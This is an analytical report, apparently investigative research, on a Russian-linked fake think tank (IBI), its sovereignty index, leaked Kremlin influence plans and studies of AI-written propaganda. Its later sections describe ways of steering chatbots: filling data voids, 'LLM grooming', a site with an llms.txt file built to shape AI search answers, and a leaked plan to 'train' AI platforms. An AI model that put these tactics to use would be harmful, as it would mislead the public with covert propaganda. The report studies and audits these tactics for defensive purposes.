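A TikTok network aimed at Moldova is a much clearer example of scale. Stratcom.md counted 259 fake accounts that distributed content made or altered with AI. They published 14,370 posts between 1 January and 14 April 2026 and received about 115.6 million views, or roughly 8,000 per post. The accounts imitated news channels and civic groups, but they used short, emotional videos and needed no experts or research papers. AI may therefore be speeding up simple propaganda more than the creation of fake institutions.

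The clearest benefit of AI for IBI was probably its set of talking analysts. In 2020, PeaceData gave its editors faces, but Nimmo and colleagues identified the pictures as fake from flaws such as mismatched frames on the editors' glasses. Six years later, IBI's operators could show an invented person speaking. But their Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers, so there is little evidence that the improvement helped them.

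### AI in every network, and detection that still worked

Meta identified generative AI in every coordinated network it described in August 2026. A year earlier, it had considered AI-generated content an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. It now calls such content a "near-standard component" of influence operations. Uses ranged from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

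Some other networks used AI more ambitiously than IBI did. A pro-Ukrainian network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria generated original articles for its fake news sites and mixed political material among them, whereas IBI's operators copied their articles. ANO Dialog's Armenian campaign produced videos in which invented people matched their profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort.

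These findings are better evidence than the IBI case for Brandt's general claim that AI is accelerating influence operations. They do not show that using AI brings an audience, since all of these networks used it and their followings differed enormously in size.

Meta also concluded that detection based on behaviour remained effective. For example, ten accounts posing as strangers may write flawless and different posts, but they look suspicious if they all log in from the same device and promote the same website within minutes of each other.

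The finding is limited because Meta's report cannot show how many networks the company missed, and Meta needed a tip from OpenAI to find IBI's accounts. Facebook's investigations of UWI and PeaceData also began with information from the FBI, although Facebook's automated systems had already removed some of their fake accounts. If a front has only a few accounts on a platform and its website is elsewhere, the platform may see too little of its behaviour to notice it.

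Meta describes the defenders' current advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite". It has not yet seen threat actors make extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. With an agent, far fewer staff could probably keep an institute's reports, translations and social media accounts up to date, but neither Meta nor OpenAI reported that IBI's operators used one.

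### Whether the assets can be scaled later

OpenAI's point about assets that "could be scaled over time" is a possible reply to these criticisms. A website costs little to maintain, and operators can keep an index online until an election or a diplomatic crisis makes it useful. On this view, IBI's small audience in its first year matters less than the operators having assets they could expand.

The Strategic Culture Foundation shows that a front can last. After ten years in English, the network promoting it had about 155 times as many followers on Facebook and Instagram as IBI's. But that network also spent about $13,000 on advertising there, and a typical front may not grow even if it lasts. UWI's following was still small after two years.

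The low cost of IBI's assets also makes them less valuable. The operators could copy the papers and index to a new website within days, but any competitor could build something similar almost as quickly. A trusted name would take much longer to build, and the exposure in August damaged the only one the operators had. If they keep using it, they will have to rely on editors who don't look it up. International Business Times ran a favourable article twenty days after the exposure, which suggests some publishers will still carry the institute's claims, at least as contributed content.

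If the operators renamed the institute, they would remove the link to OpenAI's report but also lose most of the benefit of earlier citations. They would keep what they had learned, such as which outlets accept outside articles. Meta observes that disruption often moves threats elsewhere without eliminating them, and Doppelganger's smaller offshoots fit that pattern. Investigators could look for a successor by searching for IBI's 49 indicators, or distinctive passages from its country reports, under another institute's name.

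## What leaked Russian plans show

Planning documents from IBI's operators would be better evidence of what they hoped to gain than comparisons with earlier fronts. Journalists have described two leaked Russian plans for fake think tanks. One closely resembles IBI, although the institute's name does not appear in the published details of either.

### The agency and the leaks

Ilya Gambashidze, a sociologist by training, founded the Social Design Agency in Moscow in 2017. The agency has run election campaigns in Russia and worked for large companies, and the FBI holds it responsible for Doppelganger. *Russia's Influence Campaign in Israel* (Blau and Czerny, 2024) puts its staff at more than 100, including Arabic and Hebrew translators. According to the US State Department, Gambashidze works under Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that supports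 President Putin.

Blau and Czerny drew on thousands of the agency's documents leaked in 2024. The news site Delfi Estonia later obtained a second, smaller set and shared it with OCCRP, an international network of investigative reporters, and with partners that included the Israeli outlet Shomrim. They published their findings in May 2026. The second set includes a screenshot of a website that did not exist until March 2026, so VSquare, which has since dated this leak to May 2025, must be mistaken.

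The second leak consists of several dozen files, including screenshots of chats between agency staff and Kremlin officials. The screenshots come from the account of Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration who oversees the agency's work. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, caution that many of the files have no clear author. A plan in Zakharova's chats may have come from the agency, her own office or somebody else.

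### An institute in Haifa

One of the files proposes a research institute in Israel. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) attributes the proposal to the agency. The planners began by noting that their propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" and a "journalistic pretext", both of which they thought they needed to get into the news and influence opinion leaders. A research institute might be quoted by editors who wouldn't quote an anonymous Telegram channel.

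Under the plans, Israeli citizens with degrees in politics, sociology, economics and philosophy would set up and run the institute. They would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month, giving Israeli and foreign media a "reputable source" to quote.

The planners expected the first six months to cost about 8.8 million rubles, which would pay for an office in Haifa, legal registration, equipment and the salaries of three Israeli founders. Blau converts this to $125,000, while VSquare gives about $80,000 for what seems to be the same budget. The difference probably comes from the exchange rate, since Blau's figure implies about 70 rubles to the dollar and VSquare's implies about 110, which is close to the rate when the planners were writing.

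On top of the money for the office and the founders, the planners wanted about 3 million rubles a month for creating and promoting content, living expenses, and "work with public opinion leaders". Over six months, that comes to 18 million rubles, twice the cost of the institute itself. They evidently did not expect a registered institute with a website to be quoted without this extra spending.

If IBI had the same purpose, its 400 or so followers on Facebook and Instagram are a poor measure of whether it worked, and the articles that used its index are a better one.

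### The "Think Tank" entry in "Projects 2026"

The second plan is part of *Projects 2026*, a leaked planning file that lists eight of the agency's projects, mostly aimed at France, Germany and Armenia. The first entry is called "Think Tank". When the planners wrote it, they had launched a website in English and were still working on its design and on "concealment". They intended to add German, French and Spanish versions and accounts on Facebook and X.

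They set monthly targets for each of the four sites:

| Type of text | Per site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked or summarised reports from respected think tanks | 50 | 200 |
| Original publications | 6 | 24 |
| Original reports | 2 | 8 |
| All texts | 58 | 232 |

The file gives the total as 230 texts, which is probably rounded. The planners also wanted 500 images and 300 social media posts a month, or about ten posts a day.

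About 86% of the texts would be reworked versions of other people's research. Similarly, nearly all the IBI articles OpenAI sampled were copies. But summarising a report is different from republishing it under a false name, and harder to expose. The planners would choose only reports "on topics favorable to us", so the site could mislead readers even if every summary were accurate.

This entry is probably not about IBI. Laine and colleagues found a screenshot in the leak of a site called the World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March 2026, which published analyses without naming authors. IBI, by contrast, relied heavily on famous names, and its domain was already more than a year old by then. The targets therefore help show how the agency plans a fake think tank, but they are not evidence of IBI's output.

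### Was IBI the institute in the proposal?

The Haifa proposal has a much stronger connection to IBI. The file was created less than two months before IBI's domain was registered in February 2025. A user under the pseudonym "Immanuel Kant" sent it to Zakharova shortly before 19 January. The Insider reports that in July 2025 IBI registered as a non-profit organisation in Israel, as the proposal had envisaged.

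ipress.ua identifies the suspected spy with ties to IBI's founders as Alexei Martynov. VSquare reports that he has acted as a front for the Russian administration. Accounts that promoted IBI also posted interviews that appeared on Doppelganger's fake news sites.

The evidence against the agency's involvement is mostly an absence of records. Blau found no indication in the documents that anyone had set up the Haifa institute, and Šlerka found no technical overlap between IBI and the agency. In its report, Meta names the agency in other cases but not in IBI's. This is stronger evidence, because Meta has tracked the agency for years and would have had a good chance of recognising the agency's usual accounts and methods.

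Blau's finding deserves limited weight because Blau was writing in May 2026, three months before OpenAI exposed IBI, and had no particular reason to look for that name. A few dozen files are also a small part of what an agency with more than 100 employees produces. Shomrim, which published Blau's article, later took part in the October investigation that connected the proposal to IBI.

IBI's absence from *Projects 2026* is a little harder to explain. If the agency had been running IBI since 2025, its planners might have listed it beside their new think tank, or at least explained why they needed another. But the file covers only some of the agency's work and has no entry for Israel.

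Another possibility is that the proposal led to IBI but the agency never ran the institute. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the research group gnidaproject found people from other Kremlin contractors in the chat server's directory. One of them was involved with ANO Dialog, the organisation behind the fake polling institute in Moldova. The group also thinks "Immanuel Kant" was probably one of Zakharova's assistants. If so, the proposal had reached the Presidential Administration by January 2025, and officials there could have given the job to a different contractor or directly to people in Israel. That would explain why IBI closely resembles the proposal and why Meta did not name the agency.

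IBI probably grew out of this proposal or a later version of it. A Russian plan for an Israeli institute and an Israeli institute promoted by Russia came eight weeks apart, which would be a considerable coincidence if they were unrelated. The evidence that the agency itself ran IBI is weaker.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- **Messages:** a chat from after January 2025 in which Zakharova approves the budget, or a file that contains IBI's web address or a draft of its index.
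- **Money:** a payment from the agency or another contractor to the founders. Meta should also have payment details for the $6,400 in advertisements, and the promoter in Israel presumably knows who handed over the cash.
- **Recordings:** unedited versions of the interviews, since only someone with access to the producers could post footage that had not yet appeared.

*Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) describes a newer leak of hacked data that identifies hundreds of Western commentators whom the Kremlin-backed site RRN approached. RRN belongs to the Doppelganger campaign, so it may help researchers to compare its contacts with the people in the recordings on the accounts promoting IBI.

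### How the operators measure success

The targets in *Projects 2026* measure output. Staff were to produce 540 videos a month for France and post 2,000 messages to social media, and another team was to edit 100 articles a month in an imitation encyclopedia for Germany. The closest measure of impact is a monthly analysis of how narratives spread among opinion leaders. None of the eight entries includes a survey or any other check on whether readers changed their minds.

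The agency has sometimes set targets for opinion. According to Blau and Czerny, it wanted half of the Israeli public to side with Russia over the war in Ukraine, which a pollster could measure. But the progress report they describe relied on other evidence. Staff wrote that "our narrative has entered the public discourse" and cited a false story about Ukrainian weapons reaching Hamas, which an Israeli commentator had supposedly repeated on television. The commentator told Shomrim that the remark was about Hezbollah and rested on facts, so the staff had taken credit for a remark that only resembled their story.

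Other targets were too easy. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports that, after two months of work, the agency wanted mainstream Israeli media to be discussing possible postwar settlements for Ukraine and alternatives to President Zelensky. Even without encouragement from Moscow, journalists discuss how wars might end, so the agency could have met this target by doing nothing.

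Some forecasts were also optimistic. In early 2025 Zakharova told a colleague that "major Israeli media outlets" had provisionally agreed to publish experts put forward by a retired American general, and gave the plan a 90% chance of success. Laine and colleagues found an interview with the general from that March, but it was on a regional radio station. The general did not remember the interview and denied any formal relationship with Russian entities.

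A contractor has reason to overstate results to the client who pays for them, and the client has few ways to check. Officials may also have reason to overstate those results to their own superiors.

The view counts in the leaked reports are hard to use. One report claims more than ten million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille. Another claims over 86 million for a story that Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai. gnidaproject attributes both reports to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fabricated news stories, and notes that they mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" that spread the stories and drew millions of views by themselves. If the group had arrangements with these counterparties, part of the total reflects its distribution network rather than public interest in the stories.

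The operators also count public exposure of their work as a success. *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder of publications about Doppelganger's work that the agency compiled for the Presidential Administration. It contained reposts of a false story, repeated by American politicians, that Zelensky's circle had bought yachts, along with articles debunking it. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, saw the same habit in the 2024 leak, writing in Foreign Affairs that the operators treated Western exposure and press coverage as achievements.

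The group may even have used the folder to claim credit for other people's work. The yacht story ran in English on DC Weekly, a site founded by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. According to gnidaproject, Dougan was a key contractor for Storm-1516 at about that time. The two groups may have cooperated, but the clippings cannot show who did what.

These habits suggest that IBI's makers may have built its elaborate infrastructure to impress a client. Hundreds of experts, a ranking of nearly 200 countries and a list of partners that includes the United Nations would look impressive in a report, whether or not anyone outside used them. Listing a professor without asking takes almost no effort and adds a line to the report. There is no direct evidence that IBI's makers thought this way, since none of their reports to a client has come to light. But the possibility is a reason not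 to treat the institute's size as a sign of a sophisticated strategy for influencing the public.

### Does publicity help the people who made it?

If operators collect articles about themselves, every report on IBI may give them something to show their client. Ofer Fridman, who specialises in Russian information warfare at King's College London, made a broader argument to Blau and Czerny about the 2024 leak. He said publishing such material serves Russia because it makes the Kremlin look more powerful than it is, whether or not the Kremlin was behind the campaign. A message in the 2026 leak supports this view. Its writer argues that running influence campaigns worldwide helps Russia "maintain the image of a superpower".

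The Kremlin did not welcome every kind of exposure. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova prepared written questions for Gambashidze, including whether he worked for a foreign intelligence agency. By June 2025, somebody was sending her updates on his movements. She was presumably angrier about the loss of secret documents than about articles on fake websites, but it is hard to believe that officials who saw the leak as good publicity would have treated Gambashidze as a possible traitor.

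The effect of publicity also depends on an operation's purpose. In September 2025, operatives left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris to get press coverage, and the internal report on the stunt ends with a long list of articles. Publicity can also help a debunked story about a yacht, because each debunking repeats the accusation to new readers, some of whom may remember the accusation but not the correction.

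A fake institute is different because its value depends on people not knowing it is fake. News reports about IBI mostly explain who was behind it and which experts had never heard of it, and they seldom repeat its claims about particular countries in detail. If readers remember only one thing from such a report, it will probably be that the institute was a fraud. The exposure did not completely discredit IBI, since a favourable article about the index appeared after OpenAI's report, but it is unlikely to have made the institute more useful as a source.

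So exposure probably hurt the institute while giving its makers something to boast about. Which effect matters more depends on whether their client pays for influence or for activity. The agency's history suggests the client pays for activity. It kept working for the Presidential Administration through 2025 despite the 2024 leak and the sanctions, even though Lyndell judges that its team has had more failures than successes.

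Staying silent would also have drawbacks. Without OpenAI's report, Meta might not have removed the accounts, and the professors on IBI's list would not have known to object. Investigators can reduce how much the operators benefit from publicity by reporting low audience figures as prominently as the deception, as OpenAI did to some extent when it called the impact limited. Actual numbers would have been harder to twist than general descriptions, since a contractor could easily quote Brandt's phrase "substantial infrastructure" to a client in Moscow and leave out her word "modest".

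## What studies show about effects on readers and chatbots

The people behind IBI may have checked whether their material changed anyone's mind, but no results have leaked. No outside researcher appears to have published a study of its effect on readers. Experiments with similar material give a rough idea of how an IBI article could affect someone who read it, but not of how many people read one.

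### Experiments with AI-written propaganda

The best-known experiment tested GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that is now long out of date. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The share who agreed with an article's main claim was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the topic, 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or threw out the weaker drafts, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

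Any current chatbot writes better than GPT-3, so fluent propaganda is no longer hard to produce. But the researchers gave each participant an article and asked for an opinion immediately afterwards. Many of the claims were also obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border, and a single article can easily sway someone who has never thought about that. IBI's claims about "cognitive sovereignty" are similarly unfamiliar, but most Europeans already have a view on the war in Ukraine.

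In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation through DC Weekly, the site that ran the false story about Zelensky's circle buying yachts. In September 2023, the site switched from copying other outlets' articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Its daily output more than doubled and its range of topics widened. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles from before and after the switch and found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

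DC Weekly therefore published more articles without becoming less persuasive. IBI's operators apparently never switched to rewriting their copied articles with AI. Doing so would have made the originals harder to find, but the institute would have lost the exact wording of real scholars.

More recent experiments have mostly tested conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 British adults, across 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a short written message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

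In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for election candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Applying these figures to IBI would be a mistake, because nobody has reported that its operators ran long political conversations with AI. The British finding about factual claims is a little more relevant, because an index contains many numbers that a writer can use in an argument.

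### Whether an expert's name helps

IBI's makers worked to look like scholars, and there is evidence that this can make claims more believable. In *The Einstein Effect Provides Global Evidence for Scientific Source Credibility Effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless but impressive-sounding statements, each attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

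A think tank may get less of this benefit than a university. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, gave Canadian government policy analysts summaries of policy research and randomly changed who had supposedly written them. The analysts found the same research substantially more credible when it was attributed to academics than to a think tank or an advocacy group. A fake institute would want to reach readers like these analysts. If other officials react the same way, IBI gained more from its borrowed professors and the papers on academic platforms than from calling itself an institute.

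Labels don't always matter, however. In *Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that making the publisher's name and logo more prominent on news headlines barely changed how accurate people thought the headlines were, apparently because people were already judging whether the claim was plausible. A reader scrolling past one of IBI's posts may likewise pay little attention to the institute's name, while an editor deciding whether to quote a ranking has more reason to look at it.

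None of these experiments used IBI's name or a fake think tank, but a researcher could easily test both. One group would read a claim about France with no source, a second would read it with IBI named as the source, and a third would also be told that OpenAI had linked the institute to a Russian operation. Comparing the first two groups would show how much IBI's name made the claim more credible, and comparing the last two would show how much of that credibility was lost when readers learned of the Russian link.

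### What happens outside a survey

Survey experiments guarantee that people see the material. On social media, most people never come across it, and those who do may already agree with it.

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to posts from the accounts they followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

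The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This does not prove that there was no effect, because they didn't randomly assign exposure, couldn't tell whether people had read the posts, and could have missed a small effect with their sample. They also studied only Twitter, while the Russian operation was active on Facebook and Instagram too.

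The two kinds of study are compatible. An article can persuade a fifth of its readers without changing a country's politics, because few people read it and many of them already agree with it. IBI's Telegram audience probably resembles the one Eady and colleagues described, because people choose to subscribe to a channel that criticises Ukraine and the German government. But operators can pay to show the Facebook and Instagram advertisements to people who would never have followed the institute.

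### A worked example

Suppose that IBI's material reached 200,000 people in a country of 68 million, roughly the population of France, and changed the views of a fifth of them. The first assumption is within the rough estimate of how many people the $6,400 in advertisements could have reached, and the second is close to the effect that Goldstein and colleagues found immediately after people read a whole article.

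On these assumptions, IBI changed the minds of 40,000 people, or 0.06% of the population. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is about fifty times the size of the change. On average, the poll would include less than one of the people IBI persuaded. To detect the change reliably by comparing polls from before and after the campaign, a pollster would have to question about ten million people each time.

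The assumption that a fifth of the 200,000 people changed their minds is very generous, because most people who see an advertisement don't read the article it links to. If 1% of the 200,000 clicked and read the article, and a fifth of those readers changed their minds, IBI would have persuaded 400 people. The lasting effect would be smaller if some of those 400 later returned to their old opinion.

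A national poll is also poorly suited to measuring the advertisements' effect. If Meta had randomly withheld the advertisements from some of the people the operators were targeting, researchers could have surveyed those people and compared them with others who saw the advertisements. Detecting a 20-point difference would have taken about a hundred people in each group, and detecting a one-point difference would have taken about 39,000 in each. Meta offers tests of this kind to ordinary advertisers, but nobody has reported one for IBI, and it is too late to run one now that Meta has removed the accounts.

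An effect too small for any poll to detect may still matter in a very close election. There, 40,000 people whose opinion had changed could decide the result if they voted and the new opinion affected their choice. But few elections are that close, and there is no evidence that IBI persuaded nearly that many people.

### Why a few experts could matter more

The leaked proposal for an institute in Israel aimed at a much smaller audience. In a passage that Šlerka quotes, the planners suggested sending the institute's research directly to the main Western media, which could pass it on to people who would never visit its website.

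An adviser who cites France's sovereignty score in a briefing for ten members of a parliamentary committee reaches few people, but those people may vote on military aid or sanctions.

Influence of this kind is very hard to measure, partly because the numbers are small. Even if researchers could compare ten legislators who had read an IBI report with ten who hadn't, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 80% of one group supporting a measure compared with 20% of the other. The groups would also differ from the start, because a legislator who accepts a report from a little-known institute may already have liked its argument. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and voters, often in private, and may not remember where they first saw a number.

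Investigators can instead look for traces, such as an IBI score in a dated briefing paper or a parliamentary question. They could then ask the person who used the score what else they had read and whether it changed their recommendation. Nobody has published a case like that so far. One case would not show how common such influence was, but it would be far better evidence than a report that someone connected with IBI had met a politician.

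Experts may also be harder to fool than the general public. A political scientist who studies sovereignty is likely to ask how IBI calculated its scores and would soon find the explanation incomplete. A generalist, such as an editor who needs a number before a deadline, is probably easier to fool.

### How a chatbot might use the index

A chatbot can pick up IBI's material from the text used to train it or from the web searches it runs to answer questions. Web search is the quicker route, because a page can appear in an answer soon after a search engine lists it. It is also easier to study, because the chatbot often links to its sources.

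AI search could give a fake institute readers who would never have found its website. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, expanded from 7 to 229 countries between 2024 and 2025. AI search showed fewer obscure sources than ordinary search but significantly more low-credibility ones. Google had left out France, the main target of IBI's Facebook and Instagram network, but French users could still ask a chatbot directly.

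The main evidence that Russian propaganda gets into chatbot answers comes from the Pravda network. In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots' answers to questions about false claims the network had spread. According to a summary by the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), all ten repeated at least some of the network's disinformation. In 56 of 450 answers (12%), the chatbots linked directly to Pravda stories that spread false claims, citing 92 different articles in all.

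NewsGuard asked some questions that a neutral user might ask, but in others it treated the false claim as true or asked for propaganda outright. Its results are therefore a better guide to how chatbots can fail than to what an average user sees.

Some researchers took these results as evidence of "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with text so that chatbots will absorb it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found little support for that idea in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their small audit of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, often with a warning. They suggested that these references appeared mainly because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. If only a propaganda site discusses an event, a chatbot that searches for the event will find that site.

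Alyukov and colleagues present this mechanism as tentative. It doesn't rule out grooming, because propagandists can also create the voids they fill by inventing stories that no reliable outlet has any reason to cover.

IBI's operators did something similar when they named their index. Before August 2026, hardly anyone had reason to write about the Burke Sovereignty Index except the institute, its promoters and the few outsiders who had come across it, so a chatbot that searched for the name would have found mostly friendly sources. The exposure largely filled that void for the institute's full name, but perhaps not for shorter names such as "Burke Index".

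### Newer audits

Four other audits have looked at whether chatbots repeat or cite state propaganda. They include NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), made with NewsGuard, and *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). The other two, from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), looked mainly at which sources the chatbots cited. Results vary widely across the four audits because they used different questions and measures.

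| Audit | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDD | About 180 questions on three conflicts, with a request for sources | 57% of answers cited state-aligned sources |
| ISD | Questions in five languages | Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 in German and French |
| NPR | Foreign propaganda claims, in chatbots and search engines | Chatbots failed less often than search engines |
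| GDI | Contested or false claims from known data voids, in two models | 70% and 71% of answers repeated the claim |

The 57% figure is less alarming than it looks. FDD counted Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as state-aligned, but both publish a lot of ordinary news. An answer about Gaza that cites either one is not necessarily false. The researchers also ended every question with "Cite your sources", which probably produced more citations than most users see.

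Unlike the other audits, NPR's compared chatbots with search engines. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, which NPR counted as failing when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Both linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates. A fake institute might therefore gain no more from chatbots than it already gained from Google, although someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may never check its sources.

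GDI found much worse results because it chose questions that only Kremlin-aligned sites had answered. For example, it asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which had not happened. In one response, Mistral Large, a French model, simply answered yes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the Russian claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Overall, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of its answers that repeated it, while Mistral did so in 20%.

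These conditions are close to those for IBI's index before the exposure. But a false report about a village is easier to recognise than a dubious score, because a chatbot can look for other accounts of the fighting, while no independent body measures Britain's political sovereignty, which IBI scored at 77 out of 100. A careful chatbot could still point out that the score comes from a single institute with an incomplete method.

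GDI also tested a possible remedy by stopping Claude from using 191 sites. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a blocklist for IBI, since a chatbot that can't open the institute's website may find the same score in Foreign Policy Blogs.

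### Writing for machines

The day after OpenAI exposed IBI, The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) described the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which seems to have been designed mainly for chatbots. It published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days. Few people would read that much about one subject, but a search engine or chatbot can draw on all of it.

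404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that every headline on the institute's site was a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as how much Palestinian land Israel has taken. The articles had no bylines. 404 Media ran the text of three through a detection tool, which classified all of it as AI-written. The site also had an llms.txt file, which gives AI systems a simplified version of its content. Piro, the American advertising firm that ran the institute, sells a service for shaping what chatbots say about a client.

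Hanover cost far more than IBI is known to have cost. 404 Media found one invoice for $900,000 to develop the project and another for $100,000 for two months of work. The larger invoice also covered video scripts and social media material, so the website may account for only part of the $900,000.

Piro also disclosed its work for Israel. It registered as a foreign agent with the US Department of Justice, uploaded its articles to the public register and put a notice at the foot of every page. By the usual definition, Hanover was not an influence operation, because it did not hide who was behind it. But a chatbot can repeat an argument from the site without the notice, and the user would then know no more about the argument's source than if Piro had kept its work for Israel secret.

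404 Media describes Hanover's apparent purpose but doesn't report a test of whether any chatbot changed its answers. Publishing a large volume of material may not be enough to change those answers on a subject as heavily covered as Israel and the Palestinians, where a chatbot can draw on thousands of established sources. If data voids, or topics with few reliable sources, matter more than volume, a little-known index such as IBI's would have a better chance of being quoted than another article about Gaza.

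*Projects 2026*, the leaked file from the Russian Social Design Agency, also includes a target for "training" six AI platforms on articles from two imitation encyclopedias, one for Germany and one for Armenia. The target was 500 a month for each country, but the file doesn't explain what one unit of "training" was. An outsider can't retrain ChatGPT, so the staff may have planned to feed the articles to chatbots in conversations or make them easier for AI companies' software to find.

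The planners also wanted to promote 200 articles a month for each country through "behavioral factors", a Russian marketing term for simulated clicks that make a page seem popular to search engines. This method is the more plausible one because many chatbots rely on search results. The file's entry for a fake think tank doesn't mention AI platforms, so it isn't evidence that IBI was meant for chatbots.

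### A test for IBI

No published audit appears to have tested whether chatbots cite the institute. CRC mentions "AI summary" links to IBI when it discusses the October hack, but gives no example or count. It also notes that AI systems visiting the hacked site would have found the parody.

A researcher could run a basic audit in a few days with four types of question:

| Type of question | Example | Sign of a problem |
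|---|---|---|
| Names the institute | What is the International Burke Institute? | The answer calls it an independent think tank |
| Uses another name for the index | How does France score on the Burke Index? | The answer gives a score without a warning |
| Names neither | Which countries are the most sovereign? | The answer uses IBI's ranking |
| Names an index that doesn't exist | How does France score on the Harlow Autonomy Index? | The answer invents a score |

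The questions that name neither the institute nor the index matter most, because they show whether IBI reaches people who have never heard of it. Someone who types in the institute's name has already come across it, perhaps in an article exposing the operation. The invented index is a control. If a chatbot makes up a score for it, a wrong Burke score from the same chatbot may also be made up, rather than a sign that the chatbot found IBI's website.

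The audit would put five questions of each type to five chatbots, ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, producing 2,000 answers. The repetitions are necessary because chatbots answer the same question inconsistently. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to presenting the capture as fact. The researcher would also have to read the answers, not just count links, because Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources.

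Of these answers, 250 would come from chatbots with web search on, in response to questions that named neither the institute nor the index. If IBI appeared in none of them, the true rate for such questions would probably be below about 1.2%. That calculation assumes the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not, so adding new questions would be more useful than repeating old ones. Asking in French, German and Hebrew would also help, since a data void in one language may not exist in another.

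An audit run now would mostly measure how chatbots handle the institute after its exposure. To learn what they said earlier, researchers could test models whose training ended before 25 August 2026 with web search turned off, although this would miss anything the chatbots had found only by searching. OpenAI may have better evidence in its records. It could count the ChatGPT answers that linked to the institute's website before that date and publish the number, if it still has the records and can protect users' privacy.
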